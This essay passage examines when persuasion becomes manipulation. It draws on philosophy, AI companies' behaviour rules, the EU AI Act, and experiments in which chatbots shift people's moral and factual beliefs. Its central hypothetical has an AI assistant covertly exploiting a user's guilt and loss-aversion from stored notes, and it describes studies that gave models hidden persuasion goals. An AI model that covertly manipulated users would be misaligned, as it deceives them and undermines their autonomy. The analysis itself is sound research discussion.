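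In the basic case they do count for something. The sting got Dana to open the report, but it left her able to judge the report and, later, Omar. If the residents had written forty pages of padding, she would have been annoyed at wasting her evening on it. If she had found that the report was slanted and that Omar must have known it, her improved reasoning would have led her to condemn him.

Her approval doesn't count when the influence has removed what she would need to object. If Omar steers her only to the first part of the report, she may thank him because she hasn't seen the part about new hostel places. If she never learns why he brought up her rival, her thanks don't show that she approves of his method either, because she is thanking him for a useful piece of news.

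Dana may also be thanking Omar only for the result. She may be glad that she read the report and still tell him to ask her next time. Her thanks came after he acted, so they can't have given him permission, though they can show that he guessed correctly what she would put up with.

David Godden, whose work Breakey discusses, sets a stricter standard. He distinguishes a person's epistemic situation, roughly how good her beliefs are, from her epistemic agency, her ability to manage them herself. He proposes that interfering with people's beliefs for their own good is justified only if it empowers them enough to understand and endorse it. Breakey doubts that one-off manipulation will do this, though he thinks years of selective teaching may do it for children.

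Dana's evening with the report probably doesn't meet this standard, because she learned about shelters, not about being needled. But she was an adult who could already judge needling before Omar tried it, so her verdict on him is more trustworthy than the verdict of Rousseau's Emile, who grows up and approves of his education using judgment that his tutor spent years forming.

### Sound arguments with something left out

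Influence can also improve someone's reasoning selectively, helping her see one side better while keeping something from her. Breakey calls a well-meaning form of this "rational manipulation". Omar does this when he holds back the list of hostels that have since shut. In rational manipulation, the persuader must be trying to convince the other person of something and have no compelling reason to expect her to leave evidence out. If the hostels were still open and Omar hid the list to win, he would not be protecting her from a mistake, and his conduct would be worse than rational manipulation.

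Breakey argues that even a well-meaning persuader wrongs the other person in three ways. She acts without his consent, since she presents her case as complete when she knows it isn't. She fails to respect him as a thinker, because she decides for him how much the evidence she left out matters. And she weakens his control over his own life, because his later choices will rest on beliefs she has arranged.

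This kind of manipulation also has practical drawbacks. Omar has brought Dana to the level of confidence that the full facts support. But if another member reads out the list of hostels at the meeting, Dana will become much more confident that closure is harmless, because nobody has told her that those hostels shut. Breakey points out that beliefs formed in this way are vulnerable when the missing evidence turns up, and that the person has lost a chance to learn from a mistake. The persuader may also be the one who is mistaken, and she has made sure that nobody will correct her.

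The condition about expectations exempts much one-sided argument. Jurors know that courts exclude certain evidence, and customers expect salespeople to praise what they sell. A persuader who is short of time may also keep to her strongest points, which Breakey doesn't count as suppression.

Variant (d), in which Omar prompts Dana to read only the reports that help his side, is harder to classify. He conceals nothing in those reports, and she is free to look for others. If she knows where he stands, she can allow for it. But they are talking over coffee, and people expect more candour in friendly conversation than in a debate. Breakey gives the example of a best friend who sells cars, from whom you might expect frank advice when you need a car. Omar could clear up the ambiguity by telling Dana that he opposes closure. His silence matters little on one evening, but over several years it would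 keep her from noticing which reports he never mentions.

The philosopher Kristoffer Ahlstrom-Vij defends some interference of this kind, arguing that it doesn't threaten people's autonomy where true beliefs matter only as a means to something else, such as a correct verdict. Breakey replies that people also value thinking things through for themselves, but he accepts that jurors mostly want to get the answer right and would accept constraints that help them do so. A committee member deciding the fate of a shelter is in a similar position. But courts tell jurors about the rules, whereas the committee has no rule letting Omar choose what Dana reads.

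### What prior consent changes

In variant (f), Dana asked Omar a year ago to needle her about her rival whenever she neglected her reading. Her request cancels the presumption against what he does, much as releasing someone from a promise cancels the duty to keep it, so he has no duty to try something else first. The needling still counts as manipulation under Gorin's definition, which has no exception for consent. If that classification is right, the example shows that manipulation need not be wrong in any respect.

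Her consent doesn't cover Omar inventing progress that her rival hasn't made, or needling her only about reports that suit him. If he does either, her earlier request arguably makes his conduct worse, because she is no longer on her guard with him.

In the basic case, Omar might say that Dana would have agreed if he had asked. Breakey accepts that we may sometimes rely on what we expect people would consent to. But Omar could have asked in a minute, and a guess is a poor substitute for Dana's answer. Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which a practice fails if it can't work when the other person understands it and consents to it. Dowding and Oprea use a "hypothetical disclosure test" to measure how manipulative an influence is.

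It is useful for Omar to imagine telling Dana about the method, but whether it would still work if she knew is a different question from whether she would mind, and her consent depends on the second. A surprise party doesn't work if the person knows about it beforehand, though most people are happy to have had one. Nagging works even when people know it is happening, and they mind it a great deal.

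Consent is harder to interpret when the person who gave it now objects. Suppose that in the week she left, Tonya told Irving to use any trick he liked if she ever started to go back. Months later she does, and she tells him to stay out of it. Her earlier instruction has considerable authority if she is only tempted, but much less if she has reconsidered and changed her mind. Irving has to judge which it is, and he will be inclined to see any change of mind as a relapse. He may still be right to act, given the danger she is in. Omar faces no comparable emergency, so if Dana tells him to leave her rival out of it, he should stop and ask her to read the report.

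## How do AI companies' rules, laws and technical definitions treat such influence?

Suppose Dana discusses the shelter vote with an AI assistant instead of with Omar. She asks it to help her write a speech in favour of closure, but still hasn't opened the residents' report. The assistant has noted from earlier conversations that guilt moves her, and that losses move her more than gains do.

The assistant uses this without telling her. It might remind her, truthfully, that she felt bad last month about not hearing her sister out, and then ask whether she has read what the residents wrote. Or it might mention that 24 of the 40 people at the other shelter found no bed, rather than that 16 found one. Either way, Dana feels uncomfortable, reads the whole report and reasons well about it.

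### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, a statement of the character and conduct it wants from them. In it, Askell and Carlsmith define manipulation as an attempt to influence someone's beliefs or actions "through illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This is a bypass account, so it raises the usual question of which decision matters. The assistant arguably bypassed Dana's judgment about whether to read the report, but not her judgment about the shelter.

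Their list of permitted methods is clearer. Claude may offer evidence, demonstrations and good arguments, and may appeal to emotions or self-interest "in ways that are accurate and relevant". It may not use persuasion techniques that "exploit psychological weaknesses or biases". The reminder about Dana's sister fails the relevance requirement, because a private quarrel has no bearing on the shelter. If the assistant had pointed out that the residents may lose their beds and that Dana hasn't heard from them, her guilt would have been about the right thing. Claude could apparently say this even if it did so because guilt works on her.

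The figure of 24 out of 40 is harder to classify. It is true and relevant, but the assistant chose the wording because Dana reacts to losses. Askell and Carlsmith also forbid "deceptive framing", though the figure probably doesn't deceive someone who can work out the other 16. In another case, they allow framing that takes account of feelings. If someone asks whether they could have saved a pet that died of a preventable illness, Claude may stress that hindsight brings clarity and that grief reflects love, as long as it doesn't claim that nothing could have been done.

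OpenAI's rules put more weight on whose aim the assistant is pursuing. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the assistant from ever steering a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own", whether by psychological manipulation, selective emphasis or other means. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, the assistant should generally give the relevant context without taking a side. If the assistant opposes closure and wants Dana to oppose it too, it clearly breaks the rule against pursuing its own agenda. If it only wants her to consider both sides, it is pursuing the balance that OpenAI asks for, so it is less clear that the agenda is its own.

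One of the document's examples suggests that OpenAI would still object. A user asks whether it is OK to celebrate Independence Day. OpenAI marks an answer as a violation because it says yes, it can be, but then urges critical conversations about the nation's history. If an assistant shouldn't openly press this user to engage in moral reflection, using guilt to bring it about is hardly better. Dana's situation is somewhat different. She is preparing a speech on a public decision and has skipped the main document, so pointing out the omission is ordinary help with a speech.

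The secrecy is a clearer problem. OpenAI forbids the assistant to pursue goals covertly, in ways that materially influence what it writes, "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level". But the relevant authority may be a developer rather than the user, and a developer's explicit instructions can override the rule. A company that builds an app for local politicians might therefore be able to authorise the use of guilt without Dana's knowledge. OpenAI also commits generally not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. That might rule this out, but the passage doesn't define manipulation.

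OpenAI has updated the document twice since then, in December 2025 and August 2026. The summaries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list new guidance on teenagers and on false premises, and smaller edits, but no change to the rule about agendas.

Both companies allow much more when the user asks for it. OpenAI expects the assistant to argue back when someone writes that taxes are bad and asks it to change their mind. Askell and Carlsmith don't count a persuasive essay as dishonest if the user requested it, because both the user and Claude know it needn't express Claude's own view. Dana could therefore ask for the strongest case against closure. She can also ask for very blunt criticism, but it is less certain whether she could ask the assistant to make her feel guilty whenever she neglects her reading, as in variant (f).

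### Google DeepMind's two definitions

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published two accounts of manipulation that treat Dana's case differently. King (2026), in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, distinguishes beneficial persuasion, which uses facts and evidence to help people make choices in their own interest, from harmful manipulation, which exploits emotional and cognitive vulnerabilities to trick people into harmful choices. Dana's case fits neither description, because the assistant exploited a vulnerability but led her to a better-informed choice.

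The technical paper behind that announcement doesn't require manipulation to lead to a harmful choice. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, define manipulation as influencing a person's decisions by "deliberately circumventing or depreciating their capacity to reason". They hold that it always does "process harm", even when the outcome doesn't harm the person. They list exploiting biases as one way to circumvent reason. The reminder about Dana's sister doesn't fit this definition easily, because the assistant exploits a weakness to get Dana to reason.

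Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants rated their view on a public policy, finance or health question from 0 to 100. Some then discussed the question with the model for at least five turns, while others read information cards. The researchers gave the model a covert goal. In one condition they told it to use particular manipulative tactics, and in another they told it not to deceive anyone or invent facts. They counted the tactics to measure process harm and used changes in belief and behaviour as a stand-in for harmful outcomes.

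Neither measure records whether people reasoned better. If Dana's confidence fell from 80 to 67 because she had read the whole report, that fall would count the same as one produced by bullying. The researchers recognise part of this problem and call the second measure "persuasive efficacy" because it includes the effects of honest persuasion. They also found that the frequency of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict how much people changed, though counting tactics may still be the right way to find out how a model treats people.

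Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, dated 17 April 2026), which the company uses to manage severe risks from its models, lists harmful manipulation among the capabilities that people could misuse. King says the relevant capability level concerns models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. The case of one councillor spending an evening with a report is far below that threshold.

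### The ban in the EU AI Act

Article 5(1)(a) of the EU AI Act bans some manipulative uses of AI. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices*. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain how the Commission interprets this and the other prohibitions, but *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the guidelines are not binding.

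The ban applies only if several conditions hold together, as the law firm Arthur Cox stresses in *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* and DLA Piper (2025) set out much the same list:

- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
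- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. They do so by appreciably impairing people's ability to make an informed decision, so that people decide as they otherwise would not have.
- The result is significant harm, or is reasonably likely to be.

Dana can read the assistant's message, so it isn't subliminal, though a lawyer could argue the technique is purposefully manipulative. If she changes her vote, she makes a decision she would not otherwise have made. But reading the report leaves her better able to make an informed decision than the summary alone did, and losing an evening is not significant harm. The ban therefore doesn't cover the example, even if the assistant manipulated her.

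The assistant's use of personal notes doesn't change this. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission regards advertising based on a person's preferences as "not inherently manipulative", as long as it doesn't use the forbidden techniques to subvert autonomy or exploit vulnerabilities.

The ban could still cover influence that improves someone's reasoning in one respect. Suppose the assistant shows Dana only the second part of the report, on the new hostel places, and she ends up 92 percent confident that closure is harmless. Her inferences are good, but the assistant has made her less able to reach an *informed* decision. If her vote leaves people sleeping on the street, that may well be significant harm, and the Act also covers harm to people other than the user.

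An influence can also improve one decision while impairing another. Suppose Dana is recovering from severe depression, and the reminder about her sister overwhelms her with guilt. She drops everything to read the report and judges it well, but the night seriously harms her. A court might find that the assistant impaired her decision about how to spend the evening, although it improved her decision about the shelter.

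The ban covers distorting the behaviour of groups as well as individuals, so the effects on other users matter too. Guilt might lead Dana to read the evidence but make thousands of others give in without reading anything, so a company that defended its assistant by pointing to Dana would be choosing its best case. Askell and Carlsmith advise Claude to imagine the whole range of people who might send the same message, because its way of responding works like a policy.

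The Act's ban requires both a forbidden technique and a harmful outcome, so it covers neither manipulation that does no significant harm nor honest arguments that lead people to disastrous decisions. Akbulut and colleagues describe the Act less precisely, as defining harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes.

### Definitions in AI research

In 2021, Kenton and colleagues at DeepMind drew on the philosophical literature for an early definition, under which an AI agent manipulates a person when the person's response benefits the agent and results from bypassed deliberation, a faulty mental state or pressure. In 2023, Carroll and colleagues called a system manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change people intentionally and covertly. This second definition fits Dana's case more easily because it doesn't require impaired reasoning or a benefit to the assistant.

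More recent papers often return to the idea that manipulation bypasses reason. *CogManip* (2026), which introduces a test of manipulative behaviour in long conversations, credits Carroll and colleagues with a definition that combines covertness, predefined goals and interference with rational deliberation. The assistant has a covert goal, but whether it interferes with Dana's deliberation again depends on which decision one looks at. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) lists emotional framing among the ways manipulators avoid scrutiny, because it can influence people through cues other than an argument's merits. In Dana's case, however, the emotional cue leads to more scrutiny.

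The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing people to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and notes that researchers disagree about where legitimate influence ends. By this description, the assistant manipulates Dana, because she doesn't know why it mentioned her sister. But the description also covers much of ordinary conversation.

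Other researchers judge influence only by its results. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) treats a significant shift in opinion as a sign of "successful persuasion and manipulation". Its definition singles out unfair or non-transparent influence as especially important but doesn't require it. In an experiment on reversing attitudes, six recent models had success rates of 82 to 99 percent. These rates don't distinguish opinions changed by good reasons from opinions changed by other means, so a teacher who convinced pupils that whales are mammals would also score well.

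*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that existing frameworks can't yet reliably separate helpful support, legitimate persuasion and manipulation. Dana's case suggests that better measurement alone won't solve this, because people who agree on everything the assistant did may still classify its behavior differently.

### Can a system manipulate without intentions?

Several of these definitions refer to deliberate influence or to a manipulator's goals, and some of the philosophical accounts depend on what the influencer wants or cares about. Both are difficult to apply to AI systems, because it is controversial whether an AI system has intentions in the sense that Omar does. Most of the definitions, however, don't require an answer to that question.

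Sometimes a person supplies the intention. Akbulut and colleagues gave the model its covert goal in their experiments, much as a developer could tell Dana's assistant to use guilt. The developer would then be manipulating her through the assistant.

In other cases nobody intends the particular tactic. According to *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, models trained on human writing may pick up its manipulative strategies and reproduce them without instructions. Carroll and colleagues' phrase "as if" is useful here because it lets researchers look for a goal in the system's behavior. They could change only the notes, so that they say guilt makes Dana more stubborn. If the assistant then stopped mentioning her sister, this would suggest that it had chosen the reminder for its effect on Dana. If it kept giving everyone such reminders, they would look more like a habit of speech.

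EU law also avoids making the ban depend on a machine's intentions. Under the provision quoted by Inside Privacy, either the objective or the effect of distorting behaviour is enough. The phrase "purposefully manipulative" is harder to apply to a system that learned its tactics from its training text, but it could apply to techniques designed to manipulate, regardless of who or what designed them.

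This is probably enough for an everyday definition. Whether we should blame the assistant may depend on whether it really wanted anything, but the reminder and its effect on Dana are the same either way.

### Does explanation differ only in its result?

Some researchers in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, have discussed whether manipulation can be defined precisely enough to build a system that avoids it. In one online exchange, a participant suggested that manipulation seems to differ from explanation only in whether people end up understanding the situation better. The assistant's influence on Dana would then count as explanation if she understood the shelter better by the end of the evening.

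A reply in the same exchange shows that better understanding is not enough to rule out manipulation. Suppose a gambler is choosing between two slot machines. She expects the first to pay 1 on average and the second to pay 2, but the true averages are 1/2 and 2/3. She overestimates both but correctly prefers the second.

Now someone shows her many honest results from the second machine, and she learns that it pays about 2/3. Her estimates are more accurate overall, since one is now right and the other hasn't changed. But she still expects the first machine to pay 1, so she switches to it and gets 1/2 instead of 2/3. The person who replied would count doing this intentionally as manipulation.

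The gambler may recover if she keeps playing, because the first machine will pay less than she expects and she can switch back, but Dana votes only once. Suppose the committee can either keep the shelter or pay for hostel vouchers, and Dana overestimates how many people each would house. The assistant could correct her figure for the shelter but not the one for the vouchers. Every belief it changed would become more accurate, and she might still choose the option that houses fewer people.

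Unlike steering Dana to one part of the report, this improves her beliefs overall, but the remaining error now affects her choice. The result leaves open whether manipulation can be defined in terms of understanding. According to the same reply, a precise definition may well exist, and the failure of simple attempts shows only that they were too simple. A better definition might depend on whether the influence improved the beliefs behind the decision, considered in relation to one another. Under that definition, an assistant that lied to get Dana to open the report would still not count as manipulative.

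### Rules on means, effects and disclosure

Rules on the means of influence have a clear practical advantage because an assistant has to choose its words before it knows how Dana will react. Akbulut and colleagues make a similar point about testing models before release, when researchers can reliably observe behaviour but not its eventual effects. Such rules correctly forbid the reminder about her sister even if Dana happens to benefit from it.

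But a strict rule against influencing people with anything but evidence and argument would also forbid much that is harmless or kind, including the gentle emphasis that Anthropic allows in a reply to a grieving pet owner. It could also allow a long campaign of sound arguments that all favour one side, like the plan in Gorin's Trust Me. Anthropic and OpenAI partly address this by also restricting selective emphasis and hidden agendas.

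Effects matter because people care what happens to them, but a rule based only on effects misjudges both honest and manipulative influence. Counting any large change of opinion as manipulation would make honest correction suspect, while counting only significant harm would let an assistant exploit users' guilt every day as long as it did little harm each time. Akbulut and colleagues warn that small harms to individuals can add up to a large harm to society. If a rule excused any influence that leaves people reasoning better, its verdict would also depend on luck, because the same reminder could have made Dana give in without reading a page.

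Askell and Carlsmith also offer a disclosure test. They treat it as a warning sign of manipulation if Claude wouldn't be comfortable telling someone how it is trying to influence them, or expects that they would be upset to find out. The person's likely reaction is more informative than Claude's comfort, because developers could train a system to be comfortable disclosing almost anything. Dana would probably resent the assistant's use of her sister, while the pet owner probably wouldn't mind learning that it had chosen its words to console.

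Even asking whether the user would be upset can give the wrong answer. A user who trusts the assistant completely may not be upset by anything it does, and a proud user may be furious that it planned even a tactful correction. Being open about the method doesn't rule out manipulation either. If the assistant told Dana it was going to make her feel guilty and then kept at it for an hour, it would still be manipulating her.

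Disclosure is more useful when it gives the user a chance to refuse. A line in the terms of service about "personalised encouragement to reflect" would hardly give Dana that chance. The assistant can tell her that her speech relies on a summary and that the residents' report bears on the speech's main claim, then offer to go through the report with her. If she says no, it can add that guilt has led her to read things before, and ask whether she wants it to appeal to her guilt in future.

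## Do AI systems built to improve moral reasoning do so, and by what means?

An assistant that goes through the residents' report with Dana helps her with one vote. Some philosophers have proposed software that would improve people's moral decisions in general. They disagree about whether the software should give advice, ask questions or try to persuade, and each proposal leaves room for manipulation.

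### An adviser that applies the user's own values

Giubilini and Savulescu point out in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2017) that people often fall short of their own moral standards because they lack time or information. Someone who wants to recycle a cup, for example, may not know what it is made of or where the rubbish from each bin goes. They propose an AI adviser that would ask the user which values matter to her, gather the relevant facts and rank her options by how well they fit those values. A Catholic and a utilitarian could therefore get different advice. Programmers would add basic filters so that the adviser never recommended killing or stealing, whatever the user's values.

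Suppose Dana tells the adviser that she cares most about keeping people from sleeping on the street. It processes the residents' report, estimates the effects of closure and recommends voting against it. She may vote better by her own standards, but the adviser has done the reasoning. Giubilini and Savulescu describe human emotions as "imperfect proxies" for calculations that people can't manage, and they expect the adviser to do those calculations. For Dana, though, the adviser is itself a proxy for reasoning, much like the frame that helps Gorin's depressed patient.

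Some of the advice might make users think. A convinced utilitarian who asks how much to give to charity may be told to give away most of his income. He can then decide to give more than he had planned, or decide that he isn't a utilitarian. When people adjust their principles and their particular judgments until the two fit, they reach what philosophers call "reflective equilibrium". The adviser doesn't need to manipulate the user to prompt this, because the surprising answer is enough to make him think.

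But Giubilini and Savulescu also want the adviser to use personal stories and games to encourage empathy, and "psychologically engaging cues" to encourage compassion. They write that it would ideally be an adviser "and perhaps even persuader". A story about one resident of the shelter could remind Dana of something she ought to consider, but it could also lead her to give that person more weight than the other thirty-nine. Giubilini and Savulescu offer no rule for keeping such a story in proportion.

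### An assistant that asks questions

Lara and Deckers, in *Artificial Intelligence as a Socratic Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (2020), object that this adviser leaves its user too passive. Once she has chosen her values, she only has to accept or reject its recommendations. If the adviser broke down, her decisions might be little better than before she used it. The adviser also gives her no reason to question the values she entered.

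Lara and Deckers (2020) propose an assistant that would hold no values of its own and question the user about hers. She would always have the first and last word. The assistant might ask what she means by a word, or whether she knows that two of her claims contradict each other or that a claim has no scientific basis. It could also warn her when she is too tired or hungry to make an important decision. *Why a Virtual Assistant for Moral Enhancement* (Lara 2021) argues that AI would do better than human teaching only if it strengthened people's capacity to decide reflectively, instead of influencing their behaviour directly.

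Questions can steer people too. One of the sample questions is "Do you know that this is not a common value?" Lara and Deckers want people to think harder when they depart from common sense, but a user who hates to stand out may just give in. If the assistant asked Dana for evidence only when she spoke in favour of closure, it would push her towards one side without stating an opinion, as Omar did when he pointed her to a single chapter.

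Lara and Deckers explicitly recommend some means of influence. They expect people to trust the assistant more than a human partner, and suggest increasing this trust through its "affective appeal", such as by matching its language to the user's personality and mood. They add that users will feel prouder of a decision because it is their own. Statistics on how often the assistant has been right would give Dana a reason to trust it, but matching her personality wouldn't, since an assistant can sound like her and still be wrong about the hostels.

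The designers of a Socratic assistant also have to decide which questions are good ones, so they need a view about which moral claims deserve a challenge. *AI Moral Enhancement* (2023) criticises the idea of an AI oracle for presuming that we already know many things we are still working out, and finds that this is a difficulty even for systems that only assist. The criticism applies less to the Socratic assistant than to an oracle.

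### Using people's trust in machines

An adviser that applies its user's values will also apply bad ones. Klincewicz (2016), in *Artificial Intelligence as a Means to Moral Enhancement*, imagines John, a racist who sees a police officer verbally abusing a Chinese person and doesn't report it. John would say he cares about justice, but telling him that justice is at stake won't help, because he has persuaded himself that it doesn't cover Chinese people in the same way.

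Klincewicz therefore wants a machine that argues with its user. It might start from premises that John accepts, use Kant's ethics or utilitarianism to argue that he ought to report the officer, and answer his objections. John might then notice that his racism conflicts with a moral theory he finds plausible, or he might trust the machine more than his own beliefs. Klincewicz finds the second possibility especially promising, because people sometimes trust automated systems more than they should, and he thinks designers could exploit that trust.

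How John's trust in the machine works makes a large difference. If it only gets him to listen to an argument he would refuse to hear from a person, he still has to judge the argument, and the trust resembles the remark that sends Dana to the report. But if he reports the officer just because the machine told him to, he is acting on trust alone, and would have walked away just as readily if the machine had told him to.

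Klincewicz replies to the charge that his machine would undermine autonomy by arguing that it persuades people rather than coercing them, and that it invites John to deliberate when he otherwise wouldn't. Klincewicz adds that the machine can't look down on John because it has no attitudes. He contrasts this with what the philosopher George Tsai calls "rational manipulation", giving people reasons in a way that hinders their thinking, such as burying them in information. (Breakey uses the same phrase for well-meant suppression of evidence.) The reply works if John thinks the argument through but not if he just obeys, and Klincewicz's appeal to misplaced trust was meant to cover that case too.

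### Advice with and without an argument

*ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl, 2025) reports a May 2023 experiment that tested whether people respond to a machine's arguments or only to its recommendation. Participants were asked whether it is right to push a stranger off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley that will otherwise kill five others. Before answering, they read advice for or against pushing him. Some saw a recommendation with an argument, while others saw the recommendation alone. The researchers attributed the advice either to ChatGPT, which had written all of it, or to a "moral advisor". They analysed the answers of the 1,269 people who could correctly say afterwards who had advised them and what the advice was.

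| Adviser named | Argument included | Thought pushing right after advice to push | Thought pushing right after advice not to push |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT | No | 77% | 23% |
| Moral advisor | Yes | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor | No | 78% | 19% |

The advice made a difference of 43 to 59 percentage points, and the arguments added nothing to its effect. This is evidence of deference, although the experiment measured only people's verdicts, not how they reached them. Krügel and colleagues suggest that people find moral dilemmas distressing and welcome any way out. Changing the named adviser made no reliable difference either, which counts against Klincewicz's hope that machines can persuade people who wouldn't listen to a human.

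Knowing that a chatbot was advising them didn't protect the participants who saw ChatGPT's name. Those who followed its advice when it came with an argument rated the advice 4.31 out of 6 for plausibility, while those who followed the same words from the moral advisor rated them 3.79. So these ratings probably reflect something other than an assessment of the argument. But the experiment covered only one famous dilemma, used two short arguments from the ChatGPT of December 2022, and gave participants no chance to answer back.

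### Conversations that move moral judgments

In more recent experiments, people talk to a chatbot. Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two versions of GPT-4o for *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026). One argued from deontological principles, on which an act's rightness depends on moral rules, and the other from utilitarian principles, on which it depends on the act's results for everyone. In the first study, 124 people judged twenty dilemmas alone. A week later they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots and judged it again, and two weeks after that they judged all twenty alone again.

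In each dilemma, a person judges whether a harmful act is appropriate. In ten of the dilemmas the harm would produce the better overall result, so the act is right under utilitarianism and wrong under deontology. In the other ten it wouldn't, so the act is wrong under both. A standard formula turns the answers into two scores. The utilitarian score is the share of harms the person rejects when the theories agree, minus the share she rejects when they conflict. The deontological score is the share she rejects when they conflict, divided by one minus the utilitarian score. Someone who rejects nine of the ten harms when the theories agree, and six of the ten when they conflict, has a utilitarian score of 0.9 − 0.6 = 0.3 and a deontological score of 0.6 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.86.

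People moved towards their chatbot's moral theory. Right after the conversations, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations on the deontological score and 0.98 on the utilitarian score, both large differences. Two weeks later, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. But the scores reflect only which answers people gave, so someone who had thought carefully about each case could get the same scores as someone who remembered what the chatbot had recommended.

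In a further experiment, with 274 Americans, the influence spread to subjects the chatbot had never raised. After discussing the dilemmas, participants rated eleven new policies, including mandatory vaccination, gun restrictions and legal abortion. The deontological chatbot raised people's deontological scores, and through them lowered their support for ten of the policies and their willingness to vote for all eleven. The utilitarian chatbot had no such effect. Both a good ethics course and indoctrination might also change how students think about questions outside the syllabus. Lyu and colleagues warn of "covert *moral engineering*", but they report no measure of whether participants noticed that their chatbot argued from a single theory.

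In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), Teng, Zhong and colleagues asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate, from 1 to 9, how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. The participants discussed four of the acts with a chatbot that secretly tried to change their ratings, and four with one that avoided moral questions. The persuading chatbot argued for leniency if someone's rating was above 5 and for strictness if it was below 5.

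Among the 47 people who returned after two weeks, the average rating fell from 7.5 to 7.0 when the chatbot argued for leniency, and was 6.8 at the end. Among the 26 people it pushed towards strictness, the average rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Extreme ratings tend to drift towards the middle when people repeat them, which could explain these changes because the chatbot always pushed towards the middle. The neutral conversations are a weak check on this, since their ratings began near the middle and had little room to drift, but Teng and colleagues report further analyses that rule it out.

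This experiment also measured changes in users' ratings, not the quality of their reasoning. The design gives some reason to think the changes weren't improvements, because the chatbot chose its side based only on the user's rating of the act. Two people who rated the same promotion 3 and 8 would have heard opposite arguments, so the side the chatbot took was no evidence about the promotion itself.

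Teng and colleagues say that participants remained unaware of the influence. Their evidence is that participants found the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. This is weak evidence, since someone can notice that a chatbot is trying to change their mind and still like it as much as another. Asking participants what they thought the chatbot was doing would have been better.

### Facts, warmth and tailoring

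The clearest evidence about means comes from research on conspiracy theories. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) investigated why conversations with AI make people doubt conspiracy theories they believe. In two experiments with 2,193 American adults, each participant described a theory and rated it from 0 to 100 before and after the AI replied. The researchers removed or altered one element of the conversation at a time.

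Most of these changes made little difference. The conversations still worked when the AI aimed only to inform, when its replies were half as long, and when the researchers presented the exchange as a debate. A single tailored message worked too. The effect shrank substantially only when the AI had to persuade people without evidence or argument, though it still told them the theory was false. People's own explanations and an analysis of the AI's messages also linked larger changes in belief to factual argument, not to rapport, stories or appeals to empathy.

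The researchers told one group of 132 people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds. The warning didn't noticeably weaken the effect, so concealing the aim wasn't necessary. But a rating from 0 to 100 doesn't show how people handled the facts, because someone who checks a chatbot's evidence and someone who is merely impressed by it can both go from 80 to 50.

The facts were also all on one side. One-sided facts do little harm when a theory is plainly false, because the full evidence is one-sided too. On the shelter vote, they would leave Dana at 40 percent instead of 67, as the residents' first chapter did. In politics, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) finds that models persuade best when they fill a conversation with facts and evidence that "appear to support" their case. Giving the model information about the user added only 0.43 percentage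 points on average, and no method of tailoring added more than one point. So a company that wanted to change Dana's mind might gain more from well-chosen facts than from notes about her guilt.

Everyday advice seems to work somewhat differently. In *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations on matters that users knew little about. The results suggest that people defer to an AI assistant more readily than to an expert, even when the assistant has no information about them. People who trusted the assistant more were more persuaded, but neither warmth nor tailoring worked by raising trust. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about AI relied on the assistant more, without trusting it more, which casts some doubt on the idea that education about AI will protect people from undue influence.

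Costello's participants responded almost only to the arguments, while Krügel's ignored them, perhaps because the two studies asked different kinds of questions. A conspiracy theorist usually has specific evidence in mind, and the AI can show that it is wrong. The trolley dilemma stipulates all the facts, so participants can't learn any new ones. Dana's question is partly factual, because it depends on how many residents would find beds, but it also depends on how much their loss should count against the money saved. The conspiracy experiments are a good guide only to the factual part.

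Even where facts change minds, people may not learn to judge for themselves. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) found that the conversations made people believe less misinformation but gave them no lasting skill at detecting it. If Dana's assistant had the same effect, she would be right about the shelter but no better at judging the next report she reads.

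### Do Socratic chatbots improve arguments?

Few of these studies measure reasoning. Favero, Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2026) tried to in a classroom experiment, reported in *Thinking Is Not Writing*. They built a Socratic chatbot called MAIKE, which looks for weak points in a student's essay and asks about them without supplying answers or text. Sixty-five pupils at Swiss secondary schools wrote essays on whether using AI changes what it means to learn, then revised them with either MAIKE or an ordinary educational chatbot that ran on the same model and was also told not to write for them.

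In MAIKE's group, 56 percent of the pupils' messages were about the ideas in the essay, compared with 44 percent in the group with the ordinary chatbot, though the evidence for a real difference is fairly weak. The essays' scores were similar in both groups. Teachers who didn't know which chatbot a pupil had used found improvement in 12 of 30 essays from MAIKE's group and 13 of 32 from the other. Three essays in the ordinary chatbot's group got worse, and none in MAIKE's did. Since every pupil had a chatbot and about an hour to revise, we can't tell from the study whether either chatbot helped.

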